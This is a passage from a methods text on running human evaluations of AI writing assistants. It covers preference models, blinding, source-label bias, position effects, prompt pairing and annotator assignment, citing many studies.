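Suppose the team adds C, a competitor's assistant. It now has three win rates and may want a single scale. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each system $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

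$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

Only the differences between scores matter, so the team can set A's score to 0, which makes $e^{s_A} = 1$. If B beats A 60% of the time, then $e^{s_B} = 1.5$, because 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60%. If C beats B two times in three, then $e^{s_C} = 3$, because 3 / (1.5 + 3) = 67%. The model predicts that C will beat A 3 / (1 + 3) = 75% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Real results rarely match a single set of scores exactly, so software finds the scores that make the observed wins most probable.

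The comparisons have to link all the systems, directly or through other systems. If the team compared only A with B and C with D, it could not put all four on one scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the statistical model also assumes an unbiased sample of comparisons.

The basic model has no place for ties. Davidson's extension, from 1970, adds a number $\nu$ that controls how common they are:

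$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(s_i+s_j)/2}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j} + \nu\, e^{(s_i+s_j)/2}}.$$

The probability that $i$ wins is $e^{s_i}$ divided by the same denominator. With $\nu = 1$ and the scores above, B beats A 40% of the time, A beats B 27% of the time, and they tie 33% of the time. Ties become rarer as the gap between the scores widens, so A and C tie only 30% of the time. A single $\nu$ may be too crude for many systems. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found errors of more than 10% when they fitted Arena's ties this way, and far smaller errors when they let $\nu$ vary between pairs.

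The model is also less accurate for closely related language models. From the models' scores, Bakshi and colleagues expected yi-large-preview to beat yi-large in 55% of decided votes, but it won 65% of the 229 decided votes. This case is extreme: the average correction for two versions of one model would raise a predicted 55% to 57%, and the correction is even smaller if ties count as half a win. One explanation is that the outputs of two versions differ in only a few details, so people agree more readily on which is better. The correction barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but a company that wants to know how often one version beats another should compare them directly.

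### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. If each pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict a 50% win rate for every pair. The team would conclude that the systems are equally good, even though each pair has a clear winner.

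Majority preferences can form a circle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks the systems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If three annotators ranked three systems at random, the majority preferences would form a circle one time in 18.

Circular preferences seem to be real but weak in practice. Using 15,001 decided Arena votes, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in head-to-head results could not be explained by any set of scores, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. In the much larger set of votes that Bakshi and colleagues studied, models that allow for circular preferences predicted new votes hardly any better than Bradley–Terry.

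Bradley–Terry can also give a surprising order when the pairwise results don't form a circle. In an example based on one of Xing's, each pair of systems meets 100 times. A beats B 60–40, A beats C 60–40, and B beats C 88–12. When every pair meets equally often, the model orders systems by total wins, so B comes first with 128 wins to A's 120, even though A beat both of the others. The company needs the 60–40 result to decide whether B should replace A, so it should report head-to-head results alongside any scores.

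### Choosing a format

Pairwise choice with a tie option works well for deciding between two systems whose outputs are often close. A forced choice makes sense when annotators can nearly always see a difference, or when a pilot shows that they use the tie option to avoid thinking. Graded preference is useful when the size of the difference affects the decision and the team can say in advance how much each grade counts.

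Ratings are better when a system has to meet a fixed standard, such as being good enough to release, or when there are too many systems to compare in pairs. Each annotator should then rate outputs from every system, so that differences in leniency cancel out. Ranking and best-worst scaling suit several short outputs that fit on one screen. Song and colleagues warn that comparing more than two longer texts makes the task harder and may reduce agreement.

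For usefulness, the writing-assistant team keeps pairwise choice but splits "No preference" into "both usable" and "neither usable", so that it can spot requests on which both versions fail. For accuracy, annotators see the two drafts side by side and mark the errors in each. The accuracy gate depends on how often each version makes a serious error, which the team could not learn by asking which draft is more accurate.

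## Hiding which system wrote which output

If annotators know that B is the new version, some will look for improvements and others for things that have got worse. *Blinding* means hiding which system produced each draft from the annotators and, where possible, from the people who analyse their answers.

| What to hide | From whom | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| System names and version numbers | Annotators | They judge the product's reputation |
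| Whether a person or a machine wrote the text | Annotators | They mark the text up or down for its author |
| The study's hypothesis | Annotators | They look for the expected result |
| Automatic scores, such as a model judge's rating | Annotators | They move their answers towards the score |
| Other annotators' answers | Annotators | They copy, so three judgements may carry little more information than one |
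| Which system each label stands for | Whoever handles exclusions and analysis | They make the choices that favour the result they hope for |

Analysts need blinding because they decide which judgements to exclude. Suppose B wins 156 of 300 usefulness comparisons (52%), and one annotator, who chose B in 10 of 30 comparisons, seems to have rushed. Excluding that annotator's judgements raises B's share to 146 of 270 (54%). An analyst who wants B to win may be more likely to call the annotator careless than one who prefers A.

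To prevent this, a colleague can replace A and B with X and Y in the data and withhold the key until the exclusions and the analysis code are final. The accuracy gate treats the old and new versions differently, so the analyst writes it twice, once with X as the new version and once with Y. A time-stamped analysis plan also helps.

### What labels do to judgements

Researchers measure the effect of knowing a text's source by showing the same texts to different people under different labels. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, compared a text by a person with one by a language model. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. Each condition produced 1,800 answers for each kind of text.

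In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) ran the same three conditions with 556 people. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of these, and participants chose the passage that better matched the style. The table gives the share of answers that favoured GPT-4's version.

| Text | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
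|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Exercises in style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

In every row, people chose the machine's text most often when they thought a person had written it. Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract a preference of "over 30%" for the human label, but this is a relative change. For rephrased paragraphs, correct labels raised the human text's share by 16 percentage points, from 48.8% to 64.8%.

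Queneau's fame may explain part of the effect in the last row, because the label gave his name. Haverals and Martin tried more neutral labels, but only with language models as judges. Those models were more sensitive to labels than people were. Together, 13 of them chose GPT-4's text 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped. A team that uses a model judge should therefore hide the source from it too.

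In other experiments, people rated one text at a time. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who read creative writing by ChatGPT and were told that either an AI or a person had written it. According to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*, a summary from the business school where Berg works, ratings were on average 6.2% lower when participants were told that an AI had written the text. The drop was not statistically significant in every experiment or on every scale.

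Labels can also make annotators disagree more. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, had 786 people rate essays and stories written with varying amounts of help from ChatGPT. Ratings fell when raters learned that ChatGPT had produced the first draft, and ratings of the same essay also varied more. Raters who were confident in their own writing lowered their ratings of these essays by 0.32 stars on a five-star scale. Disclosure also reduced the share of ChatGPT-drafted essays among the top-rated ones, but it hardly changed the ranking of stories.

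Some experiments found that source labels had little or no effect. Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, showed 142 young adults messages against vaping. Labels narrowed the AI messages' lead from 0.13 to 0.02 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change how people ranked the messages. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, credited to an expert AI model, a human expert or nobody. The label did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the argument was. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College found that people rated a short story lower when it carried an AI label, but spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it. Labels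 seem to affect behaviour less than they affect ratings and choices, which human evaluations usually collect.

A label's effect on ratings may be larger when the same person sees both AI and human labels, as in a pairwise comparison. In the translation study *Human or machine?*, participants gave texts labelled as AI 12.35 points out of 15 and texts labelled as human 13.67. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, each person saw either an AI label or no stated source, and ratings of trustworthiness, interest and understanding hardly differed. Lim and Schmälzle's study is an exception, because the labelled group saw both labels and its judgments still shifted only slightly. The studies also used different kinds of text, so the number of labels is only one possible explanation for the different results. Several of the largest studies used data collected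 between 2023 and mid-2025, and attitudes may have changed since.

### Comparing a machine with a person

Suppose annotators take $\beta$ points off any text they believe a machine wrote, and let $q$ be the rating they would give without that belief. When they compare B with A, the penalty cancels:

$$(q_B - \beta) - (q_A - \beta) = q_B - q_A.$$

When they compare B with a human writer H, it stays in the result:

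$$(q_B - \beta) - q_H = (q_B - q_H) - \beta.$$

For Queneau's exercises, readers without labels preferred GPT-4's versions, while readers with correct labels split about evenly.

Blinding still matters for A and B, because annotators may favour a brand they like or assume that a newer version is better. None of these experiments had people compare two named AI systems, so they don't show how large that bias would be, but hiding a version number takes almost no effort.

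There is one good reason to show the labels. A publisher that has to tell readers a machine wrote a story may want to know how they respond to the story with that notice on it, and the win rate with labels measures this. A blind comparison measures the response to the text alone, so a team that needs both results should use separate groups of annotators.

### How annotators can recognise a system

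People still wonder about the source when the label is removed. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a person had written the argument, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

The most obvious leak is an output that names its source. *The Leaderboard Illusion* traced 64 private models on Arena to 10 providers by asking the anonymous models who they were. Only 14 others remained unidentified. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity. Annotators in the writing-assistant study can't ask such questions, because the team chooses the prompts, but a draft may still contain the product's name.

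Style is harder to hide. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a reply. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, bold text and lists, a classifier was still right 73.1% of the time. The models' wording also differed, with ChatGPT often beginning with "certainly" and Claude often using "according to the text". The models were from 2024, and newer ones may write differently. A system that declines requests in a fixed phrase may be just as easy to recognise after a few refusals.

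Versions of one product should be harder to tell apart than products from different companies, but A and B may still be distinguishable. The classifier identified which of four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model wrote an output 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it chose between two sizes, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Public votes have a practical problem: someone who recognises a model's replies can vote for it repeatedly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attacker who chooses the prompts, collects replies directly from known models and trains a classifier to recognise the model they want to promote. *InterPol* (2026) found in simulations that attackers who identified models more accurately needed fewer votes to change a model's rank.

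An annotator has seen far fewer examples than these classifiers, which learned from about 10,000 replies per model. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review, reports that people in several studies did little better than chance at telling AI text from human text. It also reports that the task was easier when people saw one text of each kind side by side, especially for experts who knew ChatGPT. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who seldom used language models detected AI text poorly, despite being confident in their answers, while five frequent users did well. Blinding that works with one group of annotators may therefore fail with another.

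### What to remove and what to leave

Removing system names, version numbers and file names that reveal the system does no harm, because users don't choose drafts based on these labels. The team should also show both drafts in the same window and font, and make them appear at the same speed. It should avoid fixed names such as "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", because an annotator who dislikes one draft from Assistant 1 may judge the next one more harshly.

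Haverals and Martin deleted introductory phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version:" from GPT-4's texts, which makes sense when the other text comes from a book. But the team should remove such a line from B's emails only if the product does, because a line that users have to delete from every email is part of what the company is evaluating.

Making the formatting or length equal changes the comparison further. If B's reports have headings and A's don't, comparing them in plain text measures how often B would win without its headings. That is a different target quantity, and the company can't use it to decide whether to release B as it is. Asking both versions for at most 100 words has the same problem, since users will receive drafts of the usual length.

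These changes may also do little to hide the source. Sun and colleagues tested them on four smaller models, and the classifier's accuracy barely fell:

| Change to the outputs | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3% |
| At most 100 words in one paragraph | 93.0% |
| Plain text only | 91.4% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 92.2% |
| Summary by another model | 57.5% |

Only summarising made recognition much harder, but annotators would then be judging the summariser's writing. People may rely on length and formatting more than a classifier does, so equalising these could hide more from them than the table suggests. A team that wants to know how much formatting contributes can run a small plain-text comparison and report it separately.

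### Testing whether the blinding worked

The team can ask annotators to guess the source of an output, with "not sure" as an option, and compare the guesses with chance. The question should come after the judging. Zhu and colleagues had their unlabelled group first guess which text a person had written and then choose the better one, so even that group was thinking about authorship. Asking after each item has a similar effect from the second item on, so it is safer to ask at the end of the session.

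The guesses give a rough idea of how much bias could remain. Suppose correct labels would shift the result by $\delta$, swapped labels would shift it equally far the other way, and a guess influences an annotator as strongly as a label does. The shift that remains despite blinding is then

$$\delta \times (\text{share of correct guesses} - \text{share of wrong guesses}).$$

In clinical trials, researchers calculate Bang's blinding index for each treatment group by subtracting the share of wrong guesses about who received which treatment from the share of right ones. If half the guesses are right and half are wrong, the index is zero.

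*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 with six senior diabetes clinicians in Britain on 144 patient questions about glucose readings. The clinicians rated the chatbot's answers and one another's without being told who had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer, giving 864 ratings. The chatbot's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' averaged 3.58. A mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between raters and between cases, estimated the gap at 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87).

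For each answer, the clinicians also guessed whether a person or a language model had written it. They were right in 80.7% of ratings, wrong in 11.6% and unsure in 7.8%. When they made a definite guess, they were right 87.5% of the time. By the formula above, about 69% of any bias that labels would have caused could have remained. Five of the six clinicians were right in 82% to 100% of their definite guesses, and the sixth was right in exactly half. The 797 definite guesses came from only these six people, so a test that treats the guesses as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

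Length was an obvious clue. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73, although the instructions had suggested 150 to 250. Guo and colleagues found no significant link between word count and overall quality ratings, but a clinician who recognised the chatbot by its long answers could still have shown bias by raising or lowering all its scores by the same amount, whatever the length of each answer.

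The direction of any bias is also unclear. The label experiments suggest that people mark AI text down, in which case the true gap would be larger than 0.78. But several coauthors rated answers or wrote the ones compared with the chatbot's, and clinicians had reviewed its drafts during development. Raters who hoped the project would succeed might have marked the chatbot up. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude some bias from recognition. They also attach SPIRIT 2025, a checklist for trial protocols with an item for stating who is blinded, including data analysts, but their methods describe blinding only for the raters.

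Accurate guesses don't prove that recognition influenced the ratings, because quality can influence the guesses. Suppose nobody can recognise A or B, but every annotator assumes that the better draft comes from the newer version, B. If B wins 56% of comparisons, 56% of the guesses will be right, even though the blinding worked. In the diabetes study, clinicians who expected a chatbot to be more thorough and patient than a busy colleague would have guessed that the best answers were the chatbot's. Many of those guesses would have been right because the chatbot's answers were better, even if the guesses didn't affect the scores.

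Comparing the scores of answers that raters thought were human with those they thought were artificial doesn't solve this problem, for the same reason. Asking annotators why they made each guess helps a little. "It used the same heading as the last one" suggests recognition, while "it was better" suggests a guess based on quality. A team with many annotators can also check whether B's lead is similar among those who guessed well and those who guessed badly. But the clearest evidence comes from assigning labels at random to a small extra set of outputs, as Zhu and colleagues did, so that what annotators believe about the source doesn't depend on quality. This misleads annotators, so the team should tell them afterwards.

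The writing-assistant team removes names and version numbers from A's and B's drafts but keeps their formatting and length. The instructions ask annotators to compare two drafts and don't mention a new version. At the end of the session, each annotator guesses which draft in each of the last few pairs came from the newer version, and explains why. If 100 independent guesses were no better than chance, between 40 and 60 would usually be right. If 85 were right, the team would have reason to read the explanations before trusting B's lead. A count between 40 and 60 would not prove that the blinding was perfect.

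## Pairing outputs, randomising their order and assigning them to annotators

After removing the names, the team has to decide which prompts the two versions will answer, which draft goes on the left and who sees which pair. These choices take very little effort to get right, but a bad one can give B a false lead that no later analysis can remove.

### Why both versions answer the same prompts

If systems A and B answer different prompts, one may score higher only because its prompts were easier. In a *paired design*, both systems answer the same prompts and the team compares them prompt by prompt, so a difficult prompt lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

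Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the variances of the two systems' scores across prompts, and let $C$ be the covariance between the two sets of scores. The difference between the scores then has variance

$$V_{\text{diff}} = V_A + V_B - 2C.$$

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together, and is zero when the systems answer unrelated prompts. If both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation across prompts is 0.5, the covariance is $0.5\sigma^2$, and the variance of the difference falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2$. Each system then needs to answer only half as many prompts for the same precision.

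In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives this formula for automatic tests and recommends pairing wherever feasible. In his worked example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by one third, but his formula gives one half. The same error affects his sample-size example, which should require about 727 questions, not 969.

Pairing helps more when the systems are similar. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions against experts' reference answers. Across questions, the scores of eight of the models correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, while those of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12. If two systems' scores have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between them by a share equal to their correlation, so it would remove 85 to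 95% of that variance among the eight models but only 12% between Claude and Gemini. Each of these scores is an average of 47 ratings, and single ratings would correlate less because they are noisier.

The usefulness judgments are already paired, because the annotator chooses between two drafts for the same request. For accuracy, the analyst has to match the two drafts for each prompt. Suppose B makes a serious error on 10% of 300 prompts and A on 6%, including 4% on which both do. If the analyst treats the two sets of drafts as unrelated, the four-point gap has a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. Comparing the drafts prompt by prompt reduces the margin to 3.2 points, before any allowance for differences between annotators.

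### Sampling the prompts and the outputs

The team draws prompts at random from the requests it wants to generalise to. It can also fix the proportion of each type of request in advance. For example, if 70% of requests are for emails, it draws 210 email requests and 90 others. It should take only one request per user, because someone who asked for the same letter five times would contribute five prompts that give much the same information about A and B. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test where many questions shared a passage.

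Each version then generates one new draft per prompt, using the settings that users get. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, makes outputs more repeatable but can change their quality. In one of Miller's examples, a model that averages 67% at the normal temperature scores 75% at temperature zero.

Generating several drafts from B and keeping the best, while A gets only one, biases the comparison in B's favour. If A and B are equally good and B gets three drafts, B wins 75% of comparisons, because each of the four drafts is equally likely to be the best and three of them are B's. With $k$ drafts, B wins $k/(k+1)$ of comparisons. Rerunning B whenever a draft breaks off halfway has a similar but smaller effect. But if the product itself writes three drafts and shows the user one, that selection is part of the system and should be included in the study.

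Judging several drafts per prompt is fair if the team treats both versions alike and doesn't select among the drafts. It averages out chance differences between drafts, but each extra draft needs its own judgement, and using that judgement on a new prompt reduces the noise from prompts as well. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, each participant put the questions to the models, so the 47 ratings of one model on one question covered 47 separately generated answers. When two participants disagreed, nobody could tell whether they had applied different standards or were reacting to differences in the answers. Participants had also collected the answers from named models before rating them without names, which weakens the blinding.

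### Which draft goes on the left

Some annotators may favour whichever draft they read first. Let $w$ be A's win rate without any such effect, and suppose that first place raises a draft's chance of winning by $d$ and second place lowers it by the same amount. If A comes first in a share $f$ of trials, its expected win rate is

$$f(w + d) + (1 - f)(w - d) = w + d(2f - 1).$$

The bias is therefore $d(2f-1)$. If $d$ is three percentage points and A is always on the left ($f=1$), A gains three points. If A is on the left half the time ($f=1/2$), the bias is zero for any $d$.

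The simplest method is to flip a coin to order each pair. With 300 pairs, A will usually be on the left in 44% to 56% of them, and a three-point position effect then biases the result by at most about 0.3 points. With 30 pairs, the usual range is 32% to 68%, and the bias can reach 1.1 points. *PerSo* (2026), a persuasion study with a small sample, randomised the order, but the correct answer happened to come second in most of the items people saw, so they chose the second option partly because it was correct.

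Exact balancing avoids this. The team makes a list with 150 "A left" and 150 "B left" entries, shuffles it and assigns the entries to the pairs. Balancing within each annotator's set and within each type of request is better still. Strict alternation would also balance the sides, but an annotator might notice the pattern.

Order can be balanced overall and still be confounded with the item. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in one of four detective stories. The side arguing for the true culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and its position was the same in every version of a story. Any difference between speaking first and second could therefore be due to differences between the stories.

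To estimate $d$, the team subtracts A's win rate on the right from its win rate on the left and halves the result. If A wins 48% of comparisons on the left and 42% on the right, $d$ is three points and A's balanced win rate is 45%. With 300 judgements, however, the estimate of $d$ is accurate only to within about six points either way, and narrowing that to one point would take roughly 9,600. Balancing takes much less work and doesn't require knowing $d$.

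Showing some pairs in both orders gives a more direct estimate, because the quality of the drafts stays the same. If the same person judges both orders,

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share choosing the first draft both times} - \text{share choosing the second both times}).$$

*AgentLens* (2026) uses a similar calculation for graded preferences, though its judges are models. Let $s(A,B)$ be the second output's advantage when A is shown first. B's lead without the order effect is then $(s(A,B) - s(B,A))/2$, and the order effect is $(s(A,B) + s(B,A))/2$. If $s(A,B) = 1.0$ and $s(B,A) = -0.6$, B leads by 0.8 and being shown second adds 0.2.

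The second showing uses up a judgement that could have gone to a new prompt. An annotator who remembers the first showing may also repeat their answer, which hides the effect.

### Whether people favour a position

In an early test, reported in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 75 Mechanical Turk workers each judge 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The answers came from models that are now old. They report only the more common of the two repeated choices (first both times or second both times), which made up 20% of pairs. Random clicking would produce about 25% of each, so the figure is no evidence of a bias. It doesn't rule one out either, because without the other share, $d$ could be anything from zero to ten points.

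In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. If position were the only cause, being second would raise a response's chance of being preferred by about 2.6 percentage points. But stronger models may have written the second response more often. Annotators' ratings of the individual responses also favoured the second, 39.3% to 33.9%, but the same people gave those ratings in the same task, so the ratings can't show whether position caused the difference.

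A larger follow-up by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *HelpSteer3-Preference*, covered 40,476 tasks on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). The average was −0.003, which shows almost no overall lean. Programming tasks averaged −0.128, a small lean towards the first response but too large to be due to chance, while other tasks leaned very slightly towards the second. The cause could again be that some models appeared more often in one position than the other.

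The recent figure based on the most votes comes from Compar:IA, a public voting site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) report that "model A" won 49.94% of the 137,293 votes that had a winner. If model A always appeared on the same side of the screen, any position effect was below about 0.3 points. However, they describe the data release as balanced by construction, and if that balancing reassigned the labels, the figure doesn't measure the effect of position.

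People seem to favour early positions when they choose from a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found this tendency much stronger in people than in most language models. I would not apply that result to a choice between drafts A and B, because reading two drafts is less work than reading a whole list.

When two texts are shown side by side, the evidence is consistent with position having an effect of a few points or none. B leads by only five points, so an effect of a few points would matter, and the team therefore shows each system equally often on the left and right.

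### What changes over a session

Tired annotators may stop reading closely. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people through successive batches of texts and measured how many times in a row they gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the last batches, although one person showed only a weak trend. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. This fall makes fatigue a plausible explanation, though a change in the mix of texts could also lengthen runs.

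When sides are random, an annotator who clicks "left" without reading gives B about half the wins, which pulls the result towards 50% without favouring either version. If that happened in a fifth of judgements, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 58%.

Annotators' standards can also drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, two annotators marked which examples they found annoying. One marked 5.6% of recent examples in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the examples were in random order, the jump affected every group of papers alike and distorted comparisons between groups less than the absolute rates. If the writing-assistant team had collected accuracy marks for A one week and for B the next, a jump like that would have looked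 like a difference between the versions.

Earlier items can affect how an annotator judges later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed a text seemed more objective when it followed several very subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but giving each annotator the items in a different random order is a simple remedy. Any such effect then adds some disagreement between annotators without consistently helping one system.

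Annotators also recognise prompts they have seen before. Someone who looked up a date to judge one pair of outputs will use that knowledge to judge the next pair for the same prompt, and may remember the earlier outputs. The team therefore shows each annotator any given prompt only once. If a design needs repeats, they should go in separate sessions.

### Latin squares and breaks

When a study has a few large blocks of material, a random order can easily put the same block last for most people. A *Latin square* prevents this by placing every block once in every position. Here four annotators work through blocks P, Q, R and S:

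| Annotator | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | S | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P | S |
| 3 | R | S | Q | P |
| 4 | S | P | R | Q |

Each block appears once in each column, so fatigue in the fourth session affects all four blocks equally. In this square, each block also directly follows every other block exactly once, which spreads out the influence of one block on the next. The blocks could also be four systems whose outputs people rate one at a time.

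Aledhari and colleagues used a balanced Latin square for their 620 combinations of model and question. They told participants to do no more than 60 ratings in a session and to take breaks between sessions, so each person needed at least 11 sessions. The work took about 60 hours per person, typically spread over a month. With 47 people and ten models the balance can only have been approximate, and the study doesn't estimate how much fatigue remained. (The "drift" in its title refers to models' answers departing from the reference answers, and not to changes in the annotators.)

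A and B appear side by side, so swapping their left and right positions serves the same purpose as a two-by-two Latin square. The team also randomises the order of pairs for each annotator and adds a break halfway through.

### Who judges which pairs

Suppose ten annotators make 30 usefulness judgements each, which uses half of the 600. The team could assign the pairs in three ways.

| Plan | Assignment | Pairs covered | What the team can estimate |
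|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges everything | All ten annotators judge the same 30 pairs | 30 | Agreement on every pair, and how each annotator's preferences differ from the others' |
| Separate blocks | Five groups of two annotators each judge their own 30 pairs | 150 | The overall win rate, and agreement within each group |
| Random partial overlap | One annotator judges each of 200 pairs, and two judge each of 50 more | 250 | The overall win rate, agreement on the shared pairs, and rough differences between annotators |

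When every annotator judges every prompt, a difference between two annotators can't come from their having seen different prompts. Aledhari and colleagues used this design, which let them estimate that 9% of the variation in ratings came from how generous participants were overall and 14% from the questions. But the writing-assistant team would learn about only 30 requests this way, and extra opinions on those 30 don't show how B does on the thousands of others.

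Giving each group of annotators a separate block of prompts covers more requests and is easy to organise. But if B wins 65% of comparisons in one block and 48% in another, the team can't tell whether the prompts or the people caused the difference. Koo and colleagues assigned each group of three workers a different instruction, so the effects of group and instruction can't be separated. Assigning prompts to blocks at random keeps the overall win rate fair. If one group judged all the emails and another all the stories, the team couldn't separate the effect of request type from the groups' tastes.

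Partial overlap links the annotators while still covering many prompts. Ten annotators can be matched in 45 ways, so 50 output pairs, each shared by two annotators, are enough for every two to have at least one in common. One shared pair is very little evidence about two particular annotators, but all 50 together give a rough measure of agreement, and the links let a statistical model separate demanding annotators from difficult prompts. Large projects often use some version of this plan. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people from a pool of more than 6,400 judged each task.

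A team can also combine assignment plans. Singh and colleagues had all three raters score 50 pairs of stories, and collected direct preferences on another 30 pairs from one rater each. They could measure agreement between raters only on the 50 shared pairs.

One assignment ruins the study: giving A's drafts to one group of annotators and B's to another. Leniency, which cancels out when the same people rate both versions, then stays in the result. With $q$ for a draft's quality and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two groups' average leniency, the difference in ratings is

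$$(q_B + a_2) - (q_A + a_1) = (q_B - q_A) + (a_2 - a_1).$$

If one group of annotators rates version A's drafts and another rates version B's, the difference in their ratings combines differences between the drafts with differences between the groups, and the data can't separate the two. If B's group is stricter about facts, it might find serious errors in 10% of B's drafts while the other group finds them in 6% of A's, even though the versions are equally accurate. More prompts would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias. Differences in leniency would roughly average out with hundreds of randomly assigned annotators per group, but five per group are far too few.

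The team chooses partial overlap. Ten annotators answer the usefulness question on 250 pairs, and ten others answer the accuracy question on the same pairs, divided in the same way. Each annotator judges 30 pairs in random order, 20 alone and 10 that one other annotator in the group also judges. B is on the left in 15 of the 30. When two annotators in a group share a pair, one sees B on the left and the other sees it on the right.

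## Choosing, training and excluding annotators

The writing-assistant team now has to find its twenty annotators. The choice depends on whose opinion the result should describe. If the company wants to know which drafts its customers would prefer, the annotators should resemble its customers. Clinicians should check whether medical advice is sound. For a leaflet that goes to every household, the annotators should come from the general public, including people who would never use a writing assistant.

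### When two groups of readers disagree

The choice of annotator population can reverse the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from American master's programmes in creative writing. Each writer received 20 passages by a well-known author, a description of the author's style and an outline of a scene, and wrote up to 450 words in that style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompts. The study collected three human excerpts for each of 50 authors and paired every one with an excerpt by a model.

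Readers saw the 150 pairs without labels, in random left-right order, and chose the better-written excerpt. For a separate question about style, they also saw the original passage and chose the closer imitation. Each pair went to three of the 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and to 19 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Three trained writers and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 resulting pairs. In total, 28 trained writers and 516 general readers made 10,920 judgements.

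With the prompted models, the odds ratio for preferring AI on writing quality was 0.13 among the trained readers and 1.82 among the general readers, where 1 means no preference. The trained readers preferred the human writers, and the general readers preferred the AI. These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each comparison enters the regression twice, once for each excerpt, so for a win rate $w$ the odds ratio is

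$$\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^2.$$

A ratio of 1.82 therefore corresponds to a win rate of only 57%. The AI's win rates, averaged over the three models in the prompted condition, were:

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 74% | 80% |

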